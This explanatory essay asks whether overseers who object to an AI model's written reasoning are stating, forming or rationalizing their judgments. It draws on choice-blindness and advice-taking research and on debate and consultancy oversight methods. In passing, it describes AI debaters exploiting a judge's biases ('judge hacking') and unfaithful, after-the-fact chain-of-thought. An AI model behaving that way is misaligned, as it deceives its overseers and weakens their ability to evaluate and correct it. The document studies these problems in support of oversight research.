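# Whether arguing against an AI model's reasoning clarifies human judgment or produces rationalization

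## What happens when an overseer disagrees with a model's reasoning

AI models often give written reasons along with their answers. An overseer is a person whose verdict on a model's output leads to a decision or is used by a developer to train a model. Overseers sometimes disagree with the model's reasons and write down why. Such an objection may accurately report why the overseer rejected the answer. But people also work out reasons while arguing, and sometimes they reach a verdict in some other way and then find a reason that fits it, usually without noticing. How often each of these happens matters for any method of supervising AI that relies on people's judgments or the reasons they give for them.

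A hypothetical research fellowship receives more applications than its staff can study closely, so a model reads each one and writes a recommendation, and a human reviewer decides. For one applicant, the model recommends "accept" and gives three reasons: the referees are enthusiastic, a published software project shows that the applicant can do research independently, and the proposed topic fits the programme. The reviewer rejects the application, commenting that the project doesn't show independence because it has four authors and nothing in the file shows which part the applicant did.

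### One objection, three histories

Suppose the reviewer opened the application before she saw the recommendation. She noticed the four names on the project, looked for a statement of who did what, found none, and was already leaning towards rejection when she came to the model's reasons. One of them relied on the very thing she doubted, and she said so. Had the file credited the applicant with most of the work, she would probably have accepted. This is articulation: she stated a ground that was already moving her judgment. A ground is a consideration that in fact moved a person's judgment, so that the judgment would tend to change without it. ("Tend" leaves room for judgments that rest on several grounds at once, where the verdict can survive the loss of one.)

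Suppose instead that she read the recommendation first and had no objection to it. The fellowship asks reviewers to test each of the model's reasons before they agree, so she started a sentence about the software project, went back to check its title, saw the four names, and realised that she could not say what the applicant had contributed. She changed her decision from accept to reject, and she looked for contribution statements in the files she read afterwards. This is formation, because arguing gave her a new reason that then guided her judgment of this application and later ones.

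Or suppose the cover letter put her off. It was stiff and oddly phrased, and by the end she had decided against the applicant, though she would never have named the letter as her reason. The form asked for an objection, so she looked through the model's reasons for one she could fault, and the software project was the easiest. She believes what she wrote. But if the applicant had been the project's only author, she would still have said no and found another objection, perhaps that the project was small. This is rationalization because she gave a reason that had not influenced her judgment, without realizing it.

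The reviewer's comment is the same each time, and the objection is equally good each time, since the project has four authors and the file doesn't describe their roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most philosophers who study reasons for action begin by separating normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Unclear authorship may be a good normative reason to reject. Whether it was this reviewer's motivating reason depends on what she would have done with a different file, which her comment doesn't show.

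Psychologists often apply "rationalization" to actions. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) describes it as acting first and then inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object, in a commentary published with the article, that people also rationalize judgments, often before they act. In their example, Dana receives $20 in change instead of $1, tells herself that such a careless cashier deserves to lose the money, and keeps it, although she would have thought this plainly wrong of anyone else. The reviewer who disliked the cover letter resembles Dana because, in both cases, something with little bearing on the merits determines the conclusion and guides the search for reasons, but is left out of the justification.

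Cushman argues that people often adopt the reasons they have concocted, which then guide later choices. A reviewer who came up with the authorship objection on Monday to defend a dislike may take it seriously by Tuesday and start marking down joint projects because they are joint. Her comment rationalized Monday's verdict but also began to form Tuesday's, so whether a reason counts as rationalization or formation depends on which judgment is being considered. Cushman thinks the process is useful on average, because habits and instincts carry sound information that the person has never put into words. The stiff letter, for example, might really have been a sign of carelessness. Ellis and Schwitzgebel put more weight on the drawback that the real basis of the judgment stays hidden and nobody else can examine it.

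### Three meanings of "clarify"

Saying that arguing with the model clarified the reviewer's judgment could mean that her stated reason matches her actual reason, that her verdicts became more accurate, or that they became more consistent, so that she treats similar applications alike. These meanings are easy to confuse, but any of them can be true without the others.

The reviewer who doubted the joint project from the start accurately stated her reason for doubting it. But she was mistaken if the applicant wrote nearly all of the software and the three colleagues supplied data. She may also be inconsistent and, when tired, approve another four-author project without looking at the names.

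A reviewer's decision can become more accurate even if the reason she gives for it is wrong. Suppose the reviewer was about to accept the application, but having to write an objection made her slow down and reread the whole file. The research plan now struck her as empty, so she rejected the application. This was the right decision, because the applicant had no workable project. But the authorship point was easier to put into words, so she wrote that down and believed it was her reason. She may not reread the next file, and then her verdicts will be no more consistent than before.

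An overseer can also become more consistent without improving her verdicts or her stated reasons. If defending her verdicts turns her distaste for awkward cover letters into a habit, she will reject every file that has one, where she used to reject about half of them. She will then treat similar files alike, but her verdicts may be worse than before, and each comment will still cite whichever of the model's reasons was weakest.

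### Reasoning text, debate, consultancy and critique

Reasoning text is the written steps or rationale that a model shows with its answer. In the best-known form, chain-of-thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, which often helps it by splitting the problem into smaller ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that, without further checks, nobody should treat this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. They consider an explanation faithful only if each step affects the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the steps, and the text leaves out no critical cause. If negating a step would leave the answer unchanged, that step did not affect the conclusion. They also ask for sound reasoning, but less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

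*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from rationalization in nearly the same terms that separate the three reviewers. A reasoning text is necessary to an answer if changing the text changes the answer. If the model answers straight from the prompt, the text is after-the-fact rationalization, however well it fits. Much seems to depend on the task. Summing up earlier work, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and can be "performative" when the model keeps writing after its answer is fixed. So the model and the reviewer may both be rationalizing. The fellowship model may have recommended "accept" because of a famous referee and added the software project as filler, in which case the reviewer has refuted a sentence that didn't affect the recommendation. Her objection can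 still be worth making. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, suggest asking whether a person can check the content of an explanation, whatever process produced it, and she can check a list of authors.

Debate is an oversight method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, here the overseer, picks one. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose in *AI safety via debate*, both models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's errors, and the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One of the paper's sample questions, "Should we interview Eve?", is also a screening case and comes with a résumé and links to past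 work. In the fellowship, a second model could bring up the four authors, so the reviewer would not have to find the flaw herself. Her verdicts would also train the debaters. To save human time, Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict the human's judgments and letting it decide most debates.

That arrangement passes on the judge's weaknesses along with her good sense. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) describes the danger that models learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases, which researchers call judge hacking. The judge's words can also affect the debate while it is under way. In the version designed for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), the judge sends the debaters comments between rounds, along with how probable she finds each answer. A judge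 who is bothered by the cover letter but writes about authorship will get more argument about authorship.

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it and decides whether to accept that answer. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half of the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people's ratings of outputs train a reward model, which then scores the outputs of the model in training. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the method rewards sounding truthful. In open consultancy, the model picks its own side. The fellowship reviewer is in roughly the same position as the judge there, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the typical user deciding whether to accept a single model's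 answer is too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, add that such people seldom start neutral, because they have beliefs of their own, may see the model's answer before or while they evaluate it, and may assume that the model is competent.

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an output, by a person or a model. The reviewer's comment is a critique, and it can affect far more than the application that prompted it.

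### What becomes of a stated reason

Her rejection settles one case. A developer can do much more with her comment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training on written feedback, arranges the methods along a range, from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce it to a single number. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, work near the fuller end: they distil an expert's written feedback into a reward model, which then grades outputs that the expert never sees. (A stronger model plays the expert in their study.)

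Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, generalize people's stated reasons even more directly. They train a model to compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better response. With only two options, the model can pick the right one even when its critique is bad, and training that rewards only the choice will reinforce the bad critique too. So they use 12,000 comparisons with human critiques to teach a helper model to list the key points a good critique of any comparison should cover. The helper then lists these points for another 48,000 comparisons where people recorded a preference but no reasons.

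If a developer puts the reviewer's comment into a system like that, "find out who did the work on joint projects" could become a standard for thousands of files. If she was articulating her judgment, the developer has extended it. If she was rationalizing, the model learns a standard that she does not use herself, and her written reasons omit the cover letter that decided the matter. The letter would still affect her verdicts, so a model that learned only from verdicts might come to penalise stiff letters, while one that learned from her comments might penalise joint work. Her rationalization could still be a sound criterion, but nobody has tested it because it has not yet decided a case.

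Even an honest and accurate reason can generalize badly. Courts have long faced this problem, because a judge who explains a decision also makes law for later cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer worried that judges see the dispute at hand as more representative than it is, and so give reasons that produce a satisfying result in that case but poor results in later ones. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), shares the worry but thinks that consulting precedents and drawing analogies to them widens a judge's view. A reviewer commenting on a model's reasoning usually has only one case to look at, without earlier ones for comparison.

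### What each account predicts

The three accounts lead to different expectations about the same reviewer.

| Situation | Articulation | Formation | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she starts to argue | She leans towards rejection because of the authorship | She gives the authorship no weight, and may lean towards acceptance | She leans towards rejection for some other cause |
| The file names the applicant as sole author | She tends to accept | She finds no such objection and tends to accept | She rejects and objects to something else |
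| The model replies with proof that the applicant did the work | She moves towards acceptance | She moves towards acceptance | She keeps her verdict and finds a new objection |
| The cover letter is fluent | Her verdict stays the same | Her verdict stays the same | Her verdict tends to change |
| Later files contain joint projects | She weighs authorship as she did before | She weighs authorship more than before | She weighs authorship as before, unless she has adopted the reason |

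The row about the model's reply comes from Ellis and Schwitzgebel. In what they call open exchange, a person's stated reason is the real basis of the belief, so refuting the reason can change the person's mind. Someone who is rationalizing, if sufficiently motivated, finds another reason. One such shift is weak evidence of rationalization, since a reviewer with two genuine grounds will also fall back on the second when the first is refuted, and a stubborn reviewer may simply distrust the model's proof. Repeated shifts with no change in the verdict are stronger evidence.

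The table leaves out accuracy because none of the accounts determines how accurate a judge will be. Michael and colleagues and Carro and colleagues score their judges on whether they pick the right answer, and a better score would be compatible with every column. That includes the rationalization column, because a good argument can persuade a judge who then credits a different argument for the decision.

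## How to test whether a stated reason is the real one

The reviewer's comment reads the same whether she is articulating, forming or rationalizing, so a researcher needs to compare it with other evidence. The researcher could examine the pattern of her decisions over many files, her explanation of a decision that someone has secretly reversed, what she does after giving the reason, or her verdict on the same file after the flaw is removed.

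### Comparing stated weights with choices

Suppose the fellowship's reviewers compare applicants in pairs, and that three attributes can matter: the referees' enthusiasm, the evidence of independent work and the fluency of the cover letter. Each applicant has a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute. In the simplest model of such choices, the reviewer multiplies every score by a weight, adds up the results and picks the applicant with the higher total:

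value = (w₁ × referees) + (w₂ × independence) + (w₃ × letter)

A weight is how much an attribute counts for her. Her stated weights are the numbers she gives when asked, which are 0.5 for referees, 0.8 for independence and 0.2 for the letter. A researcher finds her fitted weights by ignoring what she says and looking for the numbers that best reproduce her choices.

For example, two applicants might have equally keen referees (0.6 each). Ann scores 0.9 for independence and 0.2 for her letter, while Ben scores 0.4 and 0.8. By the reviewer's stated weights, Ann wins by 1.06 to 0.78, but the reviewer picks Ben. A single choice like this could be a slip. If she keeps preferring the better letter over dozens of pairs, the weights fitted to her choices might be 0.3 for referees, 0.2 for independence and 0.7 for the letter, which put Ben ahead by 0.82 to 0.50. A colleague might state the same weights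 and make choices that actually depend on independence.

| Attribute | Stated by both | Fitted, this reviewer | Fitted, her colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referees | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Independence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Letter | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with stated weights | | −0.94 | 0.94 |

The last row is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly in step). With s for stated weights, f for fitted weights and a bar for an average, it is

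r = Σ(s − s̄)(f − f̄) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(f − f̄)²]

For this reviewer, the stated weights differ from their average by 0, 0.3 and −0.3, and the fitted weights differ from theirs by −0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives a numerator of −0.15. The denominator is √(0.18 × 0.14), or about 0.159, so r is about −0.94. If she had stated every weight 0.1 higher, r would be the same, so the measure does not detect uniform exaggeration.

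Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared the weights people said they gave to each attribute of an option with weights fitted to their choices. Their five studies included 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out someone else's weights. Each chooser decided 100 times between two homes to rent or two films, with nine attributes of each set out in a table. Choosers were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The 147 decision scientists who were given a description of the homes task predicted 0.44 on average, and only three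 guessed as high as 0.80.

The good result comes partly from people who relied on a single attribute and only had to name it to score close to 1. About half of those choosing homes did this. Without these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. Morris and colleagues could identify them by fitting models of shortcuts in addition to the full weighing model, which best described only 40% of choosers. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weighed every attribute, so they probably underestimated people's self-knowledge. People were worse at describing their method than their weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of three common shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

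A person can report her reasons accurately without introspection, by looking back over her choices and inferring what she cared about. To test this, each observer saw all of one chooser's decisions and tried to name the weights behind them, with a bonus for accuracy that the choosers didn't get. The choosers' average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. So an outsider can infer a fair amount from behaviour alone, but the choosers knew something more. Morris and colleagues think this was plausibly introspection. It could also have been knowledge of their own past habits, though people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their chooser demographically did no better than others.

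Individual accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted how accurate a person would be, including how much insight people believed they had. An overseer's confidence in her own reasons is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, got a less favourable result with a similar method. Their participants chose among hypothetical schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and test results, and then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Estimating weights from choices adds noise, so even simulated respondents who chose exactly according to people's stated weights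 reached only about 0.79, but real people still fell well short of that. Parents of high-school-aged children, who had good reason to have thought about schools, did about as well as a general sample.

The two sets of correlations measure different things. Morris and colleagues asked whether the attributes a person says matter more to her do matter more in her choices. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and asked whether the people who claim to weigh it heavily, such as graduation rates, weigh it more than other people do. Someone may know that she cares more about graduation rates than about test results without knowing whether she cares about them more than her neighbour does. Cash and Oppenheimer also estimated each person's weights from 14 choices, where Morris and colleagues had 100. Cash and Oppenheimer's lower correlations therefore don't contradict the higher ones Morris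 and colleagues found. More usefully for oversight, Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that people would have chosen differently in 16% to 21% of cases if they had applied the weights they claimed. If overseers are similar, a system built on their stated criteria would disagree with their own verdicts about that often.

The method has two drawbacks for testing a reviewer's written objection. It describes a tendency over many files, so it cannot show whether authorship decided this one. It can also detect only influences the researcher thought to score. If nobody rates the cover letters, their effect will look like noise or like the effect of some attribute that tends to accompany a fluent letter, and the reviewer's stated weights may then seem more accurate than they are.

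### Swapping the answer

Much of the doubt about self-reports goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that people explain their choices mostly by applying general theories about what causes such choices, as a bystander would. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) retells their best-known example, in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position. Instead, they cited differences they thought they had perceived.

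The stockings study is an awkward example to generalize from because the stockings were identical, so participants had no good reason to give when the researchers asked for one. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that their results don't survive an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what a researcher wants to hear. It also faults them for treating similar explanations from participants and outside observers as a sign that participants had poor access to their own reasons. The two groups would also agree if the participants knew their reasons and the observers guessed them correctly. Morris and colleagues' design largely avoids this problem because it scores both groups against the choices themselves.

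The 1977 paper lacked a situation in which the researcher knows that a stated reason is false. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody was continuing the paper's experimental work, although it was among the most cited in consciousness research. Their remedy was to study choice blindness, people's failure to notice when they don't get what they chose. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, were handed the photograph and were asked to explain their choice. In three of 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. A later study, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*,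 reports that participants in the original experiment missed 87% of the swaps as they happened, and that 70% were still undetected after the experiment.

They then explained choices they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had, which cannot have influenced their choice. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, their reasons for swapped and genuine choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. This makes it hard to recognize a rationalization by how it sounds. But some people described features of the face they had originally picked, and those may well have been their true reasons, even though they hadn't noticed the swap.

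People often fail to notice when their stated moral views have been reversed, though they might be expected to remember these better than a slight preference between two strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, either general principles or issues then in the Swedish news. They then had participants read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. By then, a slip of paper had come off the questionnaire, reversing the meaning of two of the three statements, so that somebody who wanted to forbid mass surveillance of e-mail now appeared to favour it. Participants caught 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues on the spot. In the debriefing, they claimed to have sensed something wrong with another 10.6% and 1.4%, respectively. 69% of participants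 missed at least one of their two reversals.

Three raters who didn't know the participants' original answers read the transcripts and agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own earlier position at least once. People noticed reversed answers slightly more often when their opinions were stronger, but they still missed almost a third of reversals when they had chosen the very end of the scale. Hall and colleagues note that this is awkward for the view that moral judgments come from gut feelings which people justify afterwards, since a reversed gut feeling ought to have felt wrong.

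The speakers didn't necessarily make everything up. A person who opposes mass surveillance may know the case for it and have given that case some weight before deciding against it. When she is shown an altered answer as her own, she can defend it with considerations she really did weigh. The experiment shows that people can argue sincerely for a verdict they didn't reach, so a sincere and coherent argument is weak evidence of how the speaker reached a verdict. It doesn't show how often people misreport their reasons when nobody has tampered with their answers.

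Wu's own experiment comes closest to an overseer's work. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses, as annotators do when they produce training data, and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times out of 20, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had preferred the response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and quoted its claim about brightness.

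The 91% figure is hard to interpret because only an explicit remark that the wrong response was on the screen counted as detection. A participant who noticed but carried on counted as blind. Altogether, 40% showed some awareness of what was going on, and nine people who had flagged no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu replies that whether participants noticed hardly matters to a developer, because the wrong label enters the training data either way. But it does matter for judging whether people know their own reasons. Many participants also seem to have had little preference to remember, since their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

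Noticing that a choice has been swapped also doesn't prove that someone knows why they made it. A reviewer might remember that she rejected an application without knowing that the cover letter was the cause. Wu tested 15 language models as judges and told them that they had preferred the response they had not chosen. Most corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only the choice remained, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%, apparently because it had been checking them against its own text. Six of the models detected nearly all the false statements in both conditions.

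### Checking what people do next

Some reasons commit a person to doing something. If the reviewer writes that from now on she will check who did the work on joint projects, the fellowship can see whether she opens the contribution statements in later files. Clinicians make many such commitments when they prescribe drugs. Prescribing software warns them about dangerous drug combinations and often requires a reason before they can override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. They found that "will monitor" was among the most common reasons.

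Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked such reasons against patients' records. They sampled 496 overrides by clinicians in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals and judged 338 of them appropriate. In 121 of those 338, the clinician had ticked "will monitor as recommended", but the records contained the necessary test in only 43 cases (35.5%). The test had to fall within a set period, such as two weeks for the heart drug digoxin. Clinicians who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. Reasons about the past matched the records more often. When clinicians said that the patient had already tolerated the combination, the records were consistent with this 80.8% of the time.

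The records can't show that about two thirds of the promises to monitor were rationalizations, because several other explanations fit equally well. Slight and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have picked a reason at random to get on with the prescription. Unlike people who are rationalizing, those clinicians wouldn't have believed the reason they gave. Others may have meant to order the test and forgotten, or the patient may have had it done elsewhere. The menu also offered only four reasons besides "other", so clinicians' choices may not have matched their actual reasons. In 80 cases clinicians chose "other" and left the text box empty, but the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of those, so a clinician can evidently have a good reason without stating it. The sample also consisted of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who may have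 been unusually impatient with the form.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found even less informative explanations at two hospitals in Riyadh. Clinicians there overrode 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years. They typed a reason 13,461 times, and 68% of these entries were nonsense, such as "S" or "CCCC". Typed reasons accounted for less than 0.5% of overrides, but the reasons clinicians chose from the menu were hardly more informative. For 37.7% of overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected", and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that they had overridden the alert. Pharmacists who examined 307 of the overrides still judged 79.5% to be appropriate, which suggests that the clinicians' decisions were mostly sound even though they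 recorded almost none of their reasoning.

The workload probably contributed a lot to this. The system issued more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient. An overseer who has to explain her verdict on hundreds of outputs a day may start entering filler like "CCCC", and a language model could help her write that filler in full sentences.

The Harvard system's alerts came from fixed rules. They named the interaction and often recommended an action, but clinicians, unlike an overseer, had no chain of reasoning about the particular patient to find fault with. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a fuller alert, for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, that explained what had triggered it and linked to the relevant guidelines. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time, most often saying that they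 would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Samal and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors had read and understood the recommendation. They may be right, since the alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart, when it made sense to wait. But "will review chart" is also easy to click. Probably one of the more accurate reasons in the dataset was a doctor's comment, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is this kind of alert).

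Checking whether reviewers follow through on their stated reasons is therefore a good way to find reasons that nobody acted on, but it doesn't reliably show why they didn't. Following through doesn't prove that a stated reason was the real one either, since the reviewer may have made it up to defend her verdict and adopted it afterward.

### Repairing the flaw

A more direct check follows from the definition of a ground. The fellowship could add the missing information about authorship, leave the rest of the file unchanged and ask her again. Researchers test whether a model's reasoning text is faithful in much the same way.

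In a hypothetical example, a fellowship's reviewers reject 120 applications and give unclear authorship as their reason. Some weeks later, the fellowship sends each reviewer the same files again, in one of three versions chosen at random.

| Version of the file | Files | Now accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | 4 |
| With a statement that the applicant wrote nearly all the code | 40 | 22 |
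| With a smoother cover letter | 40 | 6 |

The unchanged files are needed as a baseline because reviewers reverse their decisions on 10% of them for no particular reason. Clearing up the authorship raises acceptances to 55%, so the stated reason appears to account for 45 percentage points. Smoothing the letter adds only five points. If these two results were reversed, the reviewers would have been rejecting applicants because of their letters while giving authorship as the reason.

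If the reviewer still rejects the applicant after the flaw she cited is repaired, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have a second genuine reason. To address this, the fellowship could ask her beforehand for everything that counts against the applicant, then repair all of it at once. If she still says no, either something she didn't state is influencing her or she is reluctant to reverse herself. New reviewers would have no earlier verdict to reverse, but sending them the repaired files would only show whether authorship matters to reviewers in general.

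A changed verdict can also mislead, because a statement of who did what makes a file look more careful. The other files should therefore gain an irrelevant statement of the same length. A deeper problem is that the test shows what moves the reviewer at the second reading, so an objection that she invented and later adopted may pass even though it played no part in the original rejection. Only a record of which way she was leaning before she began to argue could distinguish that case from the articulation of a reason she already had.

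When a reviewer objects to a model's reasoning, the fellowship can change the facts of the application, as above, or correct the model's text, for instance by deleting the claim that the software project shows independence while keeping the recommendation to accept. A reviewer who still rejects the applicant after that deletion hasn't necessarily rationalized, because she may have objected to the argument for being bad and rejected the applicant on other grounds. It would be better to ask her separately whether the claim is wrong and whether she would accept the recommendation if the claim were right.

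Cash and Oppenheimer's calculation is related to this test, but it replaces people's weights and works out what they would have chosen, whereas a repair experiment would have them choose again.

### When self-reports are likely to be accurate

People described their choices most accurately in Morris and colleagues' studies, where nearly all the conditions favoured accuracy. The attributes were few and plainly labelled, and people made the same kind of choice 100 times. They were told to watch how they were choosing and were questioned soon afterwards. Morris and colleagues warn that most real choices don't come as tables of attributes, and that people may be less aware of influences nobody has pointed out to them. They also expect reports to be less accurate for choices about other people, where someone may not want to know about a bias or admit it. Reports were least accurate where the real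 influence was something no one would think of as a reason, such as the position of a pair of stockings, and where people had little stake in the explanation they gave.

An overseer who scores many similar outputs against a short rubric is much like the people choosing homes. Someone who compares two chatbot responses on a subject she knows nothing about, and never sees either again, is closer to Wu's annotators. The fellowship reviewer is in between. She reads dozens of comparable files and could probably say, with some accuracy, how much referees and past projects influence her. But she is also judging a person and reading prose, which can put her off in ways that no rubric lists.

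The reviewer has also just read three reasons supplied by the model. In the studies of homes and films, the table listed the attributes that the options differed on, so participants were looking for their reasons in the right place. The model's reasons support accepting the applicant, and they may not include whatever turned the reviewer against him. If the form asks her to object to the model's reasoning, those reasons limit her answer, much as the menu limited the clinicians' answers. Her comments are therefore likely to be more reliable about how she ranks the criteria she knowingly applies than about whether something else decided the case. Reviewers are unlikely to bring up cover letters, so the fellowship would have to score or vary the letters to find out whether they matter.

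## How advice moves a judgment, and why its timing matters

An overseer who reads a model's answer is receiving advice, even if her job is to judge it. Psychologists have studied for decades how advice changes people's judgments. They mostly use numerical questions, because these let them measure how far a judgment moved as well as whether it changed.

### Measuring the pull of advice

In the standard experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then makes a final estimate. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them each of their answers next to one from an anonymous student, drawn at random, and let them revise. They earned a bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. Researchers now use the same steps with AI advisors. In *More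 Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile, read an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and predicted again.

The weight of advice is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a student first dates the canal to 1905, learns that an advisor said 1830, and settles on 1885. She moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so the weight is −20/−75, or about 0.27. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 1905 and 1 if she had switched to 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so her revision reduces her error from 36 years to 16. Moving halfway would have left her less than two years off, because her guess was too late and the advisor's was too early. Errors rarely cancel this neatly, but they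 do so often enough that averaging two equally good, independent estimates tends to beat relying on one. Researchers therefore often treat 0.5 as the sensible weight when the advisor and the participant know about equally much.

Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. The best weights, which he calculated from the true dates, averaged 0.44. Underusing the advice reduced their accuracy only slightly. Their average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8, and adding the missing 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3% to 6%. Students who had done better on their own gave the advice less weight (0.20, against 0.33 for the others).

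Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. The average was 32% when the advisor's description suggested poor advice and 48% when it suggested good advice. Some studies that found less movement appear to have gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

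People give AI advice similar weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. A second analysis of the same forecasts, which gives more influence to cases where the forecast and the advice were far apart, puts both at 0.55. Because the method of analysis alone can shift the weights by more than 0.1, small differences between studies don't mean much.

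An average weight can also hide how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) point out that someone who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours with a machine's help, and most did average their estimates with the machine's.

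The measure misses some effects of advice. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) found in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that when a good advisor largely agrees with people, their estimates hardly change but their confidence rises. So a model that shares a reviewer's first impression could make her much surer of it while appearing to have no influence. Bailey and colleagues also note that researchers usually record a move away from the advice as a weight of zero, as if the person had ignored it.

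Most of these experiments also differ from an overseer's work. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), the advisor in the typical study is an anonymous peer, and the participant decides within minutes. An overseer may read the same model's recommendations for months and form a view of how good they are.

### Why people underuse advice

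Yaniv's explanation, first proposed with Kleinberger in 2000, is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the advisor's. The student may remember a photograph of the canal that looked Edwardian, while the advisor's "1830" comes without reasons. This would explain why students who knew more took less advice, since they could think of more evidence for their own dates.

Another explanation is that people overrate themselves. Yaniv replies that his less knowledgeable students relied more on others, which a general habit of self-flattery wouldn't cause. People may also search their memories selectively, so that once the student has said 1905, she mostly recalls things that fit it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* adds that people may stay too close to their first estimate just because they start from it, and that several of these mechanisms can operate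 together.

How to interpret the reviewer's objections depends on which explanation is right. If Yaniv's is, her reasons against the model's advice are the ones that led to her own view, and stating them is articulation. If she searches selectively, she finds some of them afterwards to support a view she already holds, which is closer to rationalization.

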